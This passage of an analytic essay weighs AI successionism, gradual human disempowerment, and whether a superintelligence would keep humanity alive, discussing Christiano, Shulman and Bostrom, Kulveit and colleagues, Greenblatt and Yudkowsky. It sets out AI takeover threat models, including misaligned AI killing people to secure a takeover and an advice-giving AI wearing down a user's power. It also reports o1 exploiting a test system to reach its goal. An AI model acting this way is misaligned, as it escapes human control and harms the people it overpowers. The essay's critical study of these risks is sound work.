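This argument is weak because nobody knows what the norms are. Bostrom calls his paper a draft and admits that we often lack knowledge of them. Because the host is silent, people can attribute almost any wish to it. One might argue that it wants humans to build superintelligence soon, since Bostrom suspects it would dislike delays that reduce the chance that superintelligence ever exists. One might equally argue that it wants young species to govern themselves, as parents may want a child to choose her own career.

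His examples also involve people who accepted an arrangement. The traveller bought a ticket and the guest rang the doorbell, but humans were born here. If powerful strangers announced that your house had always been theirs, you might follow their rules out of prudence without thinking you owed it to them. A distant host also needn't reduce what people can do on Earth. Unlike the townspeople, humanity could be a very minor party in the cosmos and still decide what happens at home.

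In 2026 the pseudonymous AI researcher Janus and others made a related claim, that no one should be "in charge of" the universe. This is an objection to rule by a single AI, and equally to humanity commanding everything within reach. The idea is attractive, and republicans, who want nobody to have a master, could agree with much of it. But the absence of a ruler is not enough to protect a weak party, which also needs some power of its own or rules that somebody will enforce. Nobody was in charge when people displaced the other mammals. No council decided to get rid of the baiji, a river dolphin. Millions of people caught fish and moved cargo, and the dolphins had no way to make them stop.

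People can want such power without wanting to run the universe, just as a woman can demand a vote without asking to be queen.

### A species that can see it coming

Gorillas never had a say in what became of the world, so human dominance didn't take one away from them. They also couldn't have prevented it, because their ancestors didn't design the first humans and no gorilla foresaw what would follow. But people are discussing superintelligence before it exists, and can still decide whether to build it and what it should be like. If people become irrelevant, they will lose a future they had planned for, and some of them will be to blame.

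Russell relies on this difference. Fortson asked why a vastly superior machine would go on working for us if we are in the gorillas' position. Russell answered that we shouldn't assume machines will treat us as we have treated other species. He wants to build them to act in people's interests while remaining uncertain what those interests are. Such a machine would defer to people and let them switch it off, because it would aim to avoid doing whatever made them want to. Gorillas never had the chance to shape human motives in this way. Russell admits that replacing today's systems with machines of this kind would take a lot more work.

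Foreseeing a danger is also much easier than avoiding it. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* describes a podcast conversation in which Russell compares humanity to a species of sloth that seems to have become addicted to a Valium-like substance in its food and can't be bothered to breed. The sloth pursues a short-term reward that leads to its ruin. Russell says that the heads of AI companies can see the danger and many are terrified by it, but that any one of them who stopped alone would go out of business and change nothing. According to Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop if everyone else does.

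So companies and governments can choose only by acting together, and they may not manage it in time. One chief executive told Russell that he doesn't expect governments to intervene effectively until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He regards that as the best case, because the alternative is that governments stay out and a larger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe comes later.

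## The case that AI successors could make up the loss

People might not mind being replaced by machines if they think well enough of them. The argument from resources assumed that machines would fill the other galaxies with something worthless. If they instead filled them with music, science, friendships and long, happy lives of their own, then nearly everything of value that the townspeople might have created there, or something just as good, would still exist. Someone who values human influence only for what it produces would say that its loss hardly mattered. She might even be glad of it if the machines used the stars better than people would have.

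Successionists think AI may or should inherit the future. Not all of them want people to die, and the town would suit some of them well. They disagree about why AI should inherit the future and whether it matters which AI does.

### Children, heirs and bootloaders

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that they would work for us for a while and then seek their fortunes in the wider universe while we, their elderly parents, faded away. A decade later, in *Robot*, he added a pension for humans, funded by taxes on robot-run companies. The economist Robin Hanson also regards future AI systems as descendants. He points out that our biological descendants will replace us too, and that their values may shock us as much as ours would have shocked our ancestors. He attributes much of the fear of AI to a fear of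 change and a preference for beings who resemble us.

Hanson is right that nobody has ever had a guarantee of what their great-grandchildren would be like. But a medieval bishop and a modern atheist both love their children, get bored and grieve for their friends, because they have the same kind of brain. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether an AI would share even that much with us.

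Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), sees succession as the natural next step in the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, life arose on at least one planet, and living things are now designing their successors. He also thinks succession is inevitable, because nobody governs the whole world and so nobody can stop researchers from working out how intelligence works. He expects them to go beyond the human level, and he argues that the most intelligent beings tend to end up with the most power. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, from the website of Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Sutton asking whether it would be "so bad" if AI systems killed us all. He called it arrogant to think that our form of life should last forever. But an outcome can be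 natural and inevitable without being good, as when the Sun eventually makes Earth uninhabitable.

Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about AI, wants only a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He could therefore regard the town as a terrible failure if its machines felt nothing. Faggella has called for international coordination so that companies don't rush to build an unworthy successor.

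Elon Musk once spoke of succession as something to fear. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls that in August 2014 he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands control to it. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

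*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Elon Musk's post to mean that AI should replace our species. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball took Musk to be claiming that humanity is building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post more cautiously, as a new version of an old warning by Musk, who still worries about AI safety.

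Musk wrote only one sentence and didn't say what should happen to people afterwards. Computers usually keep their bootloaders because they need them at the next restart, which would fit his suggestion that humans could serve as a backup for superintelligence. So the post is poor evidence that he wants humanity gone. But he did measure humanity's success by what its machines go on to do, which is the central idea of successionism.

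### What makes a good successor

"When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the most careful attempt to say when an AI's flourishing would matter morally. By "unaligned" he means only that the AI isn't trying to do what its makers want. He calls such an AI a "good successor" if handing it the universe is better than taking a gamble with a 90% chance of producing aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

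If a future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a successor has to be worth at least 90 to count as good. Christiano said that, if forced to guess, he would say unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover about 25% of the value that people lose by failing to align it. He added that more thought could move this number down to 0% or above 90%.

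Christiano distinguishes whether an AI's suffering matters from whether the universe would be better if the AI got what it wants. Sympathetic people tend to confuse the two, though either can be true without the other. A conscious tyrant can suffer, so it would be wrong to torture him, but that is no reason to let him run the country. Christiano thinks what an AI wants matters much more for the distant future than whether it can suffer.

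He also distrusts the comparison with children. Companies build AI systems to do useful work, so we might just as well compare those systems to corporations. Christiano finds it as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies and maximising something like profit as to imagine, as optimists do, our digital children spreading and making strange new art. The automated PepsiCo's makers could train it to win sympathy, so it could be much better than people at seeming human, and anyone who doubted that it deserved the universe would look like a monster.

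Still, he thinks some unaligned AI systems would be good successors. One reason is the golden rule. If we met the people of Alpha Centauri, most of us would feel we shouldn't cheat them just because they were alien. An AI we couldn't align would be rather like an alien, except that we got here first and can decide whether it ever exists.

He develops this with a thought experiment that he admits is completely insane:

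1. A civilisation simulates the evolution of life until intelligent beings appear who are slightly less advanced than itself.
2. It shows them the real world and hands them control.
3. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and gain somebody else's, and none would have to run a 10% risk of extinction.
4. Selfish civilisations would spoil the exchange by accepting a new world and keeping the old one. So the simulators test the simulated people, and release only those who would have made the same offer to others.
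5. Anyone deciding whether to make the offer may be inside such a test, which gives them a selfish reason to be generous.

If only a tenth of civilisations would pass, the simulators would need about ten attempts on average. The plan is useless as engineering, but it helps with the moral question. Beings who evolved as we did, and who would treat us as we treat them, seem to have as good a claim to the stars as we have. An AI that a company trained to answer questions and write software has a very different history, so the argument gives its claim much less support.

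Christiano treats building a good successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too hard. He doesn't recommend it if people can build an aligned AI, because they could still choose a successor later.

### Whether the machines would feel anything

If the machines have no experiences, most people would say their music and science are worth nothing to the machines themselves. A few philosophers disagree, because they think it is good for a being to get what it wants even if it feels nothing. But succession loses much of its appeal if nobody is there to enjoy the result.

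In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues that sophisticated machines will probably be conscious, whether or not they are aligned. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, consciousness has probably arisen at least twice, so it can't be a very rare accident. Barnett also notes that most theories of consciousness explain it by the way a brain processes information, which a computer could copy. He thinks wanting a paperclip is no stranger than wanting a luxury watch, and an AI with such a goal might still feel satisfaction when it achieved it.

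The octopus is encouraging but doesn't settle much. Octopuses and humans both have nerve cells and bodies to feed and protect, so we can't infer much from them about a machine that has neither. Soares and Yudkowsky think a superintelligence won't necessarily be conscious in the ways that matter, and nobody has a test that could prove them wrong.

Consciousness also might not be enough to make up the loss. Barnett expects economics to decide how many conscious machines exist. He argues that if conscious workers are cheaper than unconscious ones, both aligned and unaligned AI will make a great many of them, so he sees little reason to expect more happiness from aligned AI. Christiano, answering a reader, doubted that an AI with other goals would create much valuable experience by accident, because nobody would be trying to create it.

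By-products can also be bad. Animals evolved to feel pain because it helps steer their behaviour, and an AI that didn't care about suffering might give its workers pain for the same reason. In that case the machines' civilisation would be worse than an empty universe, and the townspeople's comfort would make up for almost none of that suffering.

### Whether intelligence brings good values

The case for accepting whatever AI comes first depends on intelligence bringing good values with it. Soares and Yudkowsky cite a *New York Times* account of an argument between Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, and thought that the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". But a competitor can win resources without making better use of them, as rats did when they wiped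 out birds on many islands.

A more respectable version of this hope is that moral truths exist and a superintelligence would discover them, as it discovers theorems. Perhaps it would, but discovering what is good doesn't necessarily make anyone want it. A skilled con man, for example, may understand his victims' feelings better than most people would, and use that knowledge to rob them.

Soares and Yudkowsky say they care about minds of every kind, including minds with nothing like human values, so they are not defending human supremacy. They want people to build superintelligence someday, and they think it would be dystopian to bind the future forever to the values of today's humans. They object to building superintelligence soon because they expect it to want resources for its own purposes and leave no room for anyone else. They think most possible minds don't value variety, so a person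 who hopes for a universe full of strange civilisations can't rely on whichever mind gains control first to create one.

Soares illustrates this with a parable. Some engineers reassure one another that their AI's values will at least be complex. The AI then burns Earth and the worlds of young alien species for fuel, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets never repeat a line, but nobody is watching, and the AI itself has never felt anything. The parable shows that a future can be complex and still worthless, though it can't show that such a future is likely.

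Barnett thinks it is unlikely, because AI systems learn from human writing and pick up human ideas of what is worth having. He also thinks people set a low standard, since most want comfort for themselves and their families, and they usually create other conscious creatures for food. So an AI that didn't share human preferences might do as much good as one that did. Barnett concludes that aligning AI may be roughly neutral for someone who cares only about total welfare, though he still favours it because it would help the people alive now. The weak point, which he partly concedes, is that an AI can learn a human concept without caring about it.

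Joe Carlsmith raises a similar difficulty for Yudkowsky in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). Yudkowsky fears that even a small difference in values would become enormous once a superintelligence pursued its values to the limit. But people's values differ too. If small differences are so dangerous, a future shaped by a stranger's deepest values might look nearly as empty to us as one shaped by an AI's. This could be a reason to worry more about humans or to worry less about AI, and it is hard to know which.

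The town's survival is some evidence that its machines care about other minds, because they have spared people they didn't need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the AI systems people might build would care about other minds, and that these would leave humans in comfort 90% of the time, while the rest would do so only 5% of the time. Two-thirds of the systems that leave humans in comfort would then be caring ones. Survival should therefore make us more hopeful about what is happening in the other galaxies. But this reasoning fails if the machines spare people because their makers trained them to care about humans in particular. Such machines could look after the town and still be indifferent to the suffering of trillions of digital workers.

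### Minds with stronger claims than ours

If the machines are conscious, they may have a better claim to the galaxies than people do. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A "super-patient" is a being whose interests count for more because it has higher moral status. Some philosophers think nothing could have higher status than a human, so Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on super-beneficiaries. They describe several ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries:

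- They may be cheap to run. If the energy that supports a human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.
- They may multiply quickly. Anyone with enough hardware could copy an adult mind at once, so digital minds could outnumber people within a fraction of a human lifetime.
- They may feel more pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of ever reproducing, while no single meal gains it nearly as much, so evolution probably made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Designers could remove that imbalance.
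- They may be easy to satisfy. A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist.

That last example makes the theory behind it look doubtful, because few people would give a wish about fourteen stars as much weight as a woman's wish to see her daughter grow up.

The other routes don't depend on that theory, and large numbers of minds that each need few resources would have strong claims on almost any view that gives them any moral weight.

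A simple utilitarian would have to give the super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. People who reject utilitarianism would face a problem too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state divides $10 trillion a year equally among 10 billion people, who get $1,000 each. If a trillion digital minds then qualify as citizens, everyone gets about $10, which might be enough to run a digital mind but not to keep a person alive. Humans would also have only about 1% of the votes. A fair state could therefore make humans irrelevant just by treating its new citizens as equals, without a revolt or a broken promise.

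On views that value creating good new lives, never making such beings would itself be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues instead that people have a reason not to create anyone whose claims would override their own.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For ordinary humans, they suggest, it may be more than 90% as good as getting everything. With 4 billion reachable galaxies, the human share would be 400,000 galaxies, while the town has a single star. So the machines' flourishing can't justify leaving people with so little, because the machines would still have almost everything if people got a far larger share.

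The compromise would require limits on how fast digital minds could multiply. Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair, because people would accept similar ones if they could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste. They are less sure whether it would be right to design digital minds that willingly support human privileges, since many people would object to parents who engineered their children's loyalties.

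### Good for whom?

If your house burns down and a stranger across the city builds a better one, the city has as many good houses as before, but you have still lost yours. Successionists judge the outcome by the total value in the world. Their opponents can agree about the total and still deny that a gain elsewhere makes up for the loss.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends this kind of partiality in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He argues that the universe has no point of view, so humans can't be important or unimportant to it. Humans are important to us, and we don't need outside justification to care about them. He imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude from human history that things would go better without us. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", rather than whether the aliens were right.

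*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post on the blog Speaking of Research, which defends animal experiments, puts Williams's question into a story about aliens who attack Earth. That makes the question too easy, since anyone may resist an unjust attack. It is harder to answer with Williams's own aliens, because they mean well.

Critics reply that people have asked which side someone is on in every racial and religious conflict, usually to stop them from thinking about who was right. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer both press this comparison, and Grau (2016) defends Williams against it in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams himself answers that racists have usually felt the need to invent some further justification, such as a false claim about intelligence, whereas people openly and sincerely give "she's a human being" as a reason to save someone. This shows that the two attitudes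 differ, but not that the reason is a good one, since people can sincerely give bad reasons. Shulman and Bostrom warn that privileging humans over digital minds might one day look like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

Even if Williams is right, loyalty supports only part of the complaint about the town. It explains why people should resist anyone who wants to remove them and why they may prefer a future that humans made. But the machines in the town don't want to remove anybody, and loyalty to humanity doesn't make a happy machine's life worthless.

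Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of successionism, has sorted views about human extinction into three groups:

- Equivalence views: extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out.
- Further-loss views: it is also bad because of what would never exist afterwards, such as future happiness, art and science.
- Pro-extinctionist views: the world would be better without us, though most people who think this condemn any violent way of getting there.

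The scheme also applies to the town. Nobody there suffers or dies early, so an equivalence theorist has little to regret. A further-loss theorist has to decide whether the machines can make up the loss, and the definition of "humanity" may hide that decision. Bostrom already counts the machines as part of humanity, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants of comparable moral status. By these definitions, AI could replace every member of our species without making humanity extinct. Torres points out that two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction but want opposite outcomes.

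Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and regards many people who hope for a digital future, including Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky, as pro-extinctionists. That label is too broad, because by Torres's own account the future Alexander hopes for would transform only those who want it, which is very different from Sutton's indifference to everyone's death. Torres is more persuasive about the transition. Its advocates describe a paradise that AI would build for people but say little about how billions who never asked for it would react, and Torres thinks the result could be war.

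Carlsmith looks for a way to treat minds unlike ours decently without surrendering to them. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among the grizzly bears of Alaska and thought of them as friends, until a bear killed him in 2003. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's gentleness but not his trust, since we can be gentle towards a strange mind without assuming that it will be gentle towards us. He is equally wary of fear that turns into a wish to control everything, including every future mind.

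He turns instead to the habits that let people with different values live side by side, such as keeping agreements and respecting boundaries. A woman who finds her neighbour's garden gnomes hideous doesn't dig them up and plant roses, even if the roses would look much better. The same habits would also rule out people enslaving conscious machines and machines seizing the world from people. If the machines took the galaxies by force or fraud, they would have wronged the townspeople, even if they then built something magnificent. The townspeople would have much less to complain about if they had understood and freely accepted a bargain that gave the machines the galaxies, even if it left them only a single star.

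## Whether a powerless humanity would be kept alive and well

The townspeople live to 150 only because the machines keep supplying them with medicine, food and sunlight. The AI company employee who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence added that it was "still much better than what I actually fear most", that everyone might die. He assumed that people could survive losing their power. If powerless people usually end up poor or dead, then irrelevance is dangerous even to someone who sees nothing wrong with irrelevance itself. Mowshowitz thinks humans are unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long.

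### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people at all. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee, even if nobody involved cares whether she gets it, because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it. She can pay because she earns money from her own work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.

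States also need the people they govern as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to build schools and keep the public reasonably content. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and some may refuse to act against a crowd that includes their relatives. Cultures depend on people too, so a way of life that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have two or three.

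People also control institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think the pressure institutions face because they need people may matter more, and that we underrate it because we have never seen a society without it.

AI could end the need that companies and governments have for people, even if it always obeyed instructions. Competing companies and rival armies will be under pressure to let AI act without waiting for human approval. Students will stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to buy machines. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy and educated, and armed drones would let it fire on a crowd without relying on soldiers who might refuse.

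### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters taxed the machines to pay everyone an income, this would only shift the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would now live on its payments, so it would gain power over them just when it had stopped needing them. If people also asked it to protect them from manipulative AI-made media, it would gain power over what they read before an election. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of those profits lobbying for more automation.

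At first people might lose only *relative* power. They would own shares or receive payments and live better than ever, while their part of the economy shrank towards zero. The town is in this position. *Absolute* disempowerment begins when people can no longer afford what they need, which could happen even in a booming economy if machines outbid them for land and energy.

Today, a hectare of wheat yields roughly 3.5 tonnes a year, which sells for perhaps $800 and could feed about 14 people. Solar panels on the same hectare might generate 700 megawatt-hours a year, worth $28,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. Farms survive because panels are expensive, there is plenty of poorer land to put them on, and people want only so much electricity. But if machines could turn any amount of electricity into something that other machines would pay for, the owners of those machines could outbid farmers for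 every sunny field. Food might then become too expensive for most people, even if films and medicines cost almost nothing.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and then die out through something like pollution, war or resource depletion. Critch's estimate is a personal judgement, and every earlier step in the argument is uncertain too.

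### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed criticism, doubts that *all* humans would lose power. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of the machines, who by default are people. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a way to prevent it. The critic guesses that all of humanity losing power to AI that does what its developers want is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

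This would make little political difference to the doctor in the town, since she is powerless either way, but it would affect her chances of survival. Human rulers need air and food themselves, so they have a reason not to boil the oceans, though they might still let other people starve.

The critic also expects people to deal with the problems as they appear, with help from AI. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* lists this among the ways researchers avoid the argument. Responding to problems as they appear is sensible when they don't reduce people's ability to respond. For example, a government can raise unemployment benefits after unemployment has risen. But if voters are losing their influence over the government, each year they wait leaves them less able to fix the problem.

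Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the strikes, political movements and open conflict that would probably follow if millions of people saw themselves losing their place in society. People also act on what they expect, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their money. Fear of irrelevance could therefore cause upheaval well before AI is capable of making anyone irrelevant. This is a good reason to doubt that humanity would lose power quietly, but a weaker reason to expect that people would win.

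*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes part of the argument more precise with a mathematical model of a person and an AI that can only give her advice. In the model, her reliance on the advice changes over time, and an adviser with its own goals can gradually reduce her power just by answering her questions. Some researchers have hoped that such an AI would be safe because it can't act on the world directly. The model shows how this loss of power could happen to one person, but measuring how often it happens would require data.

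*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, though the rate was higher in conversations about topics such as relationships. The study also suggests how such small effects might add up. People will compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with AI working alone. If the people in the winning teams mostly pass on what the AI recommends, the economy could drift away from human values even while people still staff every office.

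### The price of sunlight

Even if people had nothing to sell and no influence, machines could keep them alive as a gift. The cost of sunlight is easy to work out. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres, at a distance *d* of 150 billion metres. The share of the Sun's output that it intercepts is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun:

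πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence enclosing the Sun in solar collectors would not leave even the small gap needed for sunlight to reach Earth. He notes that the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault then had about $170 billion, and that $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault would not give someone $77 just because he would hardly miss it, and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to treat Earth's sunlight the same way.

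Yudkowsky's argument works against the narrow claim it targets, that humans would be safe from an uncaring superintelligence because the solar system is so large. Arnault might well spend $77 on something, but he would do so because he wanted it, and the size of his fortune would explain very little. If a superintelligence did want to keep people alive, it wouldn't even need to leave the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. Eight billion human bodies, at about 100 watts each, use 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of that sunlight.

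Perhaps a superintelligence would be content with a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the Sun's energy alone. Yudkowsky doubts this because companies want AI that keeps working at hard problems. During a security test in 2024, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. It found another weakness in the test system, started the program itself and made it print the secret o1 was meant to find. Yudkowsky also argues that if a company built an easygoing superintelligence, it or a rival would then build a more ambitious one. The o1 case is good evidence that training produces persistence, but it isn't much evidence about whether an AI that had finished its task would go on to want the Sun's energy.

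### How much kindness would be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, agrees that completely indifferent AI systems with all the power would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks they might care slightly, and that this could be enough because keeping people alive would take so few resources. Working around humans would mainly delay the AIs' expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that this delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. The sunlight Earth receives is negligible by comparison, at about 10^-30 of the output of all the reachable stars.

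AI systems might care slightly about people because they learned from human writing, or because they hoped to trade with aliens who cared. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance of at least a small motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. It could fail if the AI were very impatient, if several AI systems were racing one another, or if the AI never got round to something so unimportant to it. Similarly, human organisations are often bad at small favours unrelated to their main business.

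An AI might also kill a great many people to make its takeover more likely to succeed, and a slight preference for their survival wouldn't stop it if it would lose everything by failing. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. Of those 25 percentage points, about 15 come from industrial growth, 5 from the takeover itself and 4 from AI that actively wants to harm people. In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin thinks the outcome would more likely be either fairly few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back.

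Nesov thinks humanity will probably survive but permanently lose power. In a forum discussion, Nesov put the chance of extinction at 15–30% and thought perhaps 90% of the remaining probability was permanent disempowerment. That implies roughly a 63–77% chance of permanent disempowerment and a 7–9% chance that humanity keeps a substantial share of the universe.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives an unusual reason for expecting the survivors to live well. Farmers treat chickens badly because chickens are useful and cruelty makes them cheaper. A superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would gain nothing by mistreating them. If it cared about humans as much as most of us would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, it would spare humanity once it could do so safely and with few resources. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, think people are in danger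 because they are useless. Both views can be right, because usefulness gives a ruler a reason to keep people alive as well as a reason to exploit them. A useless population therefore depends much more on the ruler's goodwill.

One commenter called this a fragile equilibrium, because people would die if the AI cared a little less, and it would share power with them if it cared a little more. But a commenter on Greenblatt's essay used invented numbers to show why the range between those two points might be wide. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each person it kills, and a star is worth 1,000 points if the AI uses it and 10 if humans do. The AI would give up almost eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it wouldn't give them even one star beyond what they needed to survive. This second commenter thought an AI with such values was possible but only about 1% likely.

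What the AI cares about also matters. Jeff Bezos paid to recover Apollo 11's rocket engines from the ocean floor, and one of them ended up in a museum. Another of Nesov's readers used this example to suggest that a superintelligence might preserve people in whatever form it liked, perhaps as stored brain scans. Nesov concedes that a stingy one could let everybody die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Humanity would then have survived, but the doctor and everyone she knew would be dead. So a high probability that humanity survives doesn't mean that people alive today are as likely to survive.

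Sparing humanity would take relatively few of the AI's resources, which removes one reason to expect extinction. Whether the AI would do so still depends on its motives. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky disagree about those motives, and their calculations of the resources required can't resolve that disagreement.

### Could people pay their way?

People might feel safer if they had something to sell to a superintelligence. Economists often appeal here to David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which a country can gain from trade even with a country that does everything worse. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and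 45 hours. A superintelligence that was better at everything might gain from trading with people in the same way.

The example assumes that the Sylvanians survive, without showing that they earn enough to eat or that Freedonia wouldn't do better by taking their land. Horses could still pull carts after people had lorries, but their work was no longer worth the hay. The hectare that grows wheat for 14 people could instead supply solar power at an average of about 80 kilowatts, or nearly 6 kilowatts per person. Once a machine can do a person's work on less power than that, the field is worth more without the people, leaving aside the cost of building the machines. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so such machines are clearly possible.

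In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work and computing power kept growing. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In this scenario, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only humans did it, growth would stop, because the number of humans is limited.

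People would still earn wages in this economy. If replacing a nurse for an hour takes computing power that could otherwise produce $50 worth of goods, an employer would pay her up to $50 an hour. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI, but this ceiling would stop them from growing with the economy. Ten billion human brains perform at most about 10^28 operations per second, and he cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10^54. Labour's share of income would therefore fall almost to zero. According to Fortune (2026), he also argues that much human work may survive because it isn't important enough to automate.

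This is better than what happened to the horses, but output in Restrepo's model comes only from labour and computing, so the model leaves out the fixed supply of farmland. If machines bid up the price of land, a nurse's wage might buy a great deal of computing but very little bread. He also assumes a competitive market in which everyone gets paid for what they contribute, which requires someone to stop the strong from taking what they want.

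Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect Restrepo's model with the old and common claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. The researcher Katja Grace answered in a 2023 essay that ants could do a lot for us, such as cleaning pipes, finding cracks in buildings and keeping other insects off crops. We don't hire them because we can't explain what we want or make agreements with them. Superintelligent machines could talk to us, so they might find us worth hiring.

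Grace is right that the usual comparison of humans to ants ignores language. But even if we could talk to ants, we would stop employing them if tiny robots were cheaper, and we would probably go on poisoning the ants in our kitchens. One of her examples is more promising, because ants that understood us could agree to leave our houses before we killed them. Similarly, people with nothing useful to sell might be able to offer a superintelligence their cooperation, as long as they could still cause it some trouble.

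### Living off property

If wages can't protect people, perhaps property can. A pensioner with shares in a chip factory doesn't need anyone to hire her. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why this would help some people much more than others.

In the past, workers and owners of capital mostly needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that can use the hammers remove that limit. Owners could then reinvest their profits in more robots without driving down the return, and almost all income would eventually go to them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* finds the same result in every standard model of sufficiently advanced automation.

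Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% have no shares. Many poorer families have most of their savings in a house, which would not help run an automated economy. Trammell and Patel think that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. A tax in one country would be less effective, because owners could move their capital abroad.

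Even shareholders could lose ground. In an invented example, a family spends all its investment income while everyone else reinvests and the economy grows by 10% a year. After a century the family is no poorer, but its share of the economy is nearly 14,000 times smaller. That could matter a great deal if the family wants to buy land, though it wouldn't matter for goods that machines can make in any quantity.

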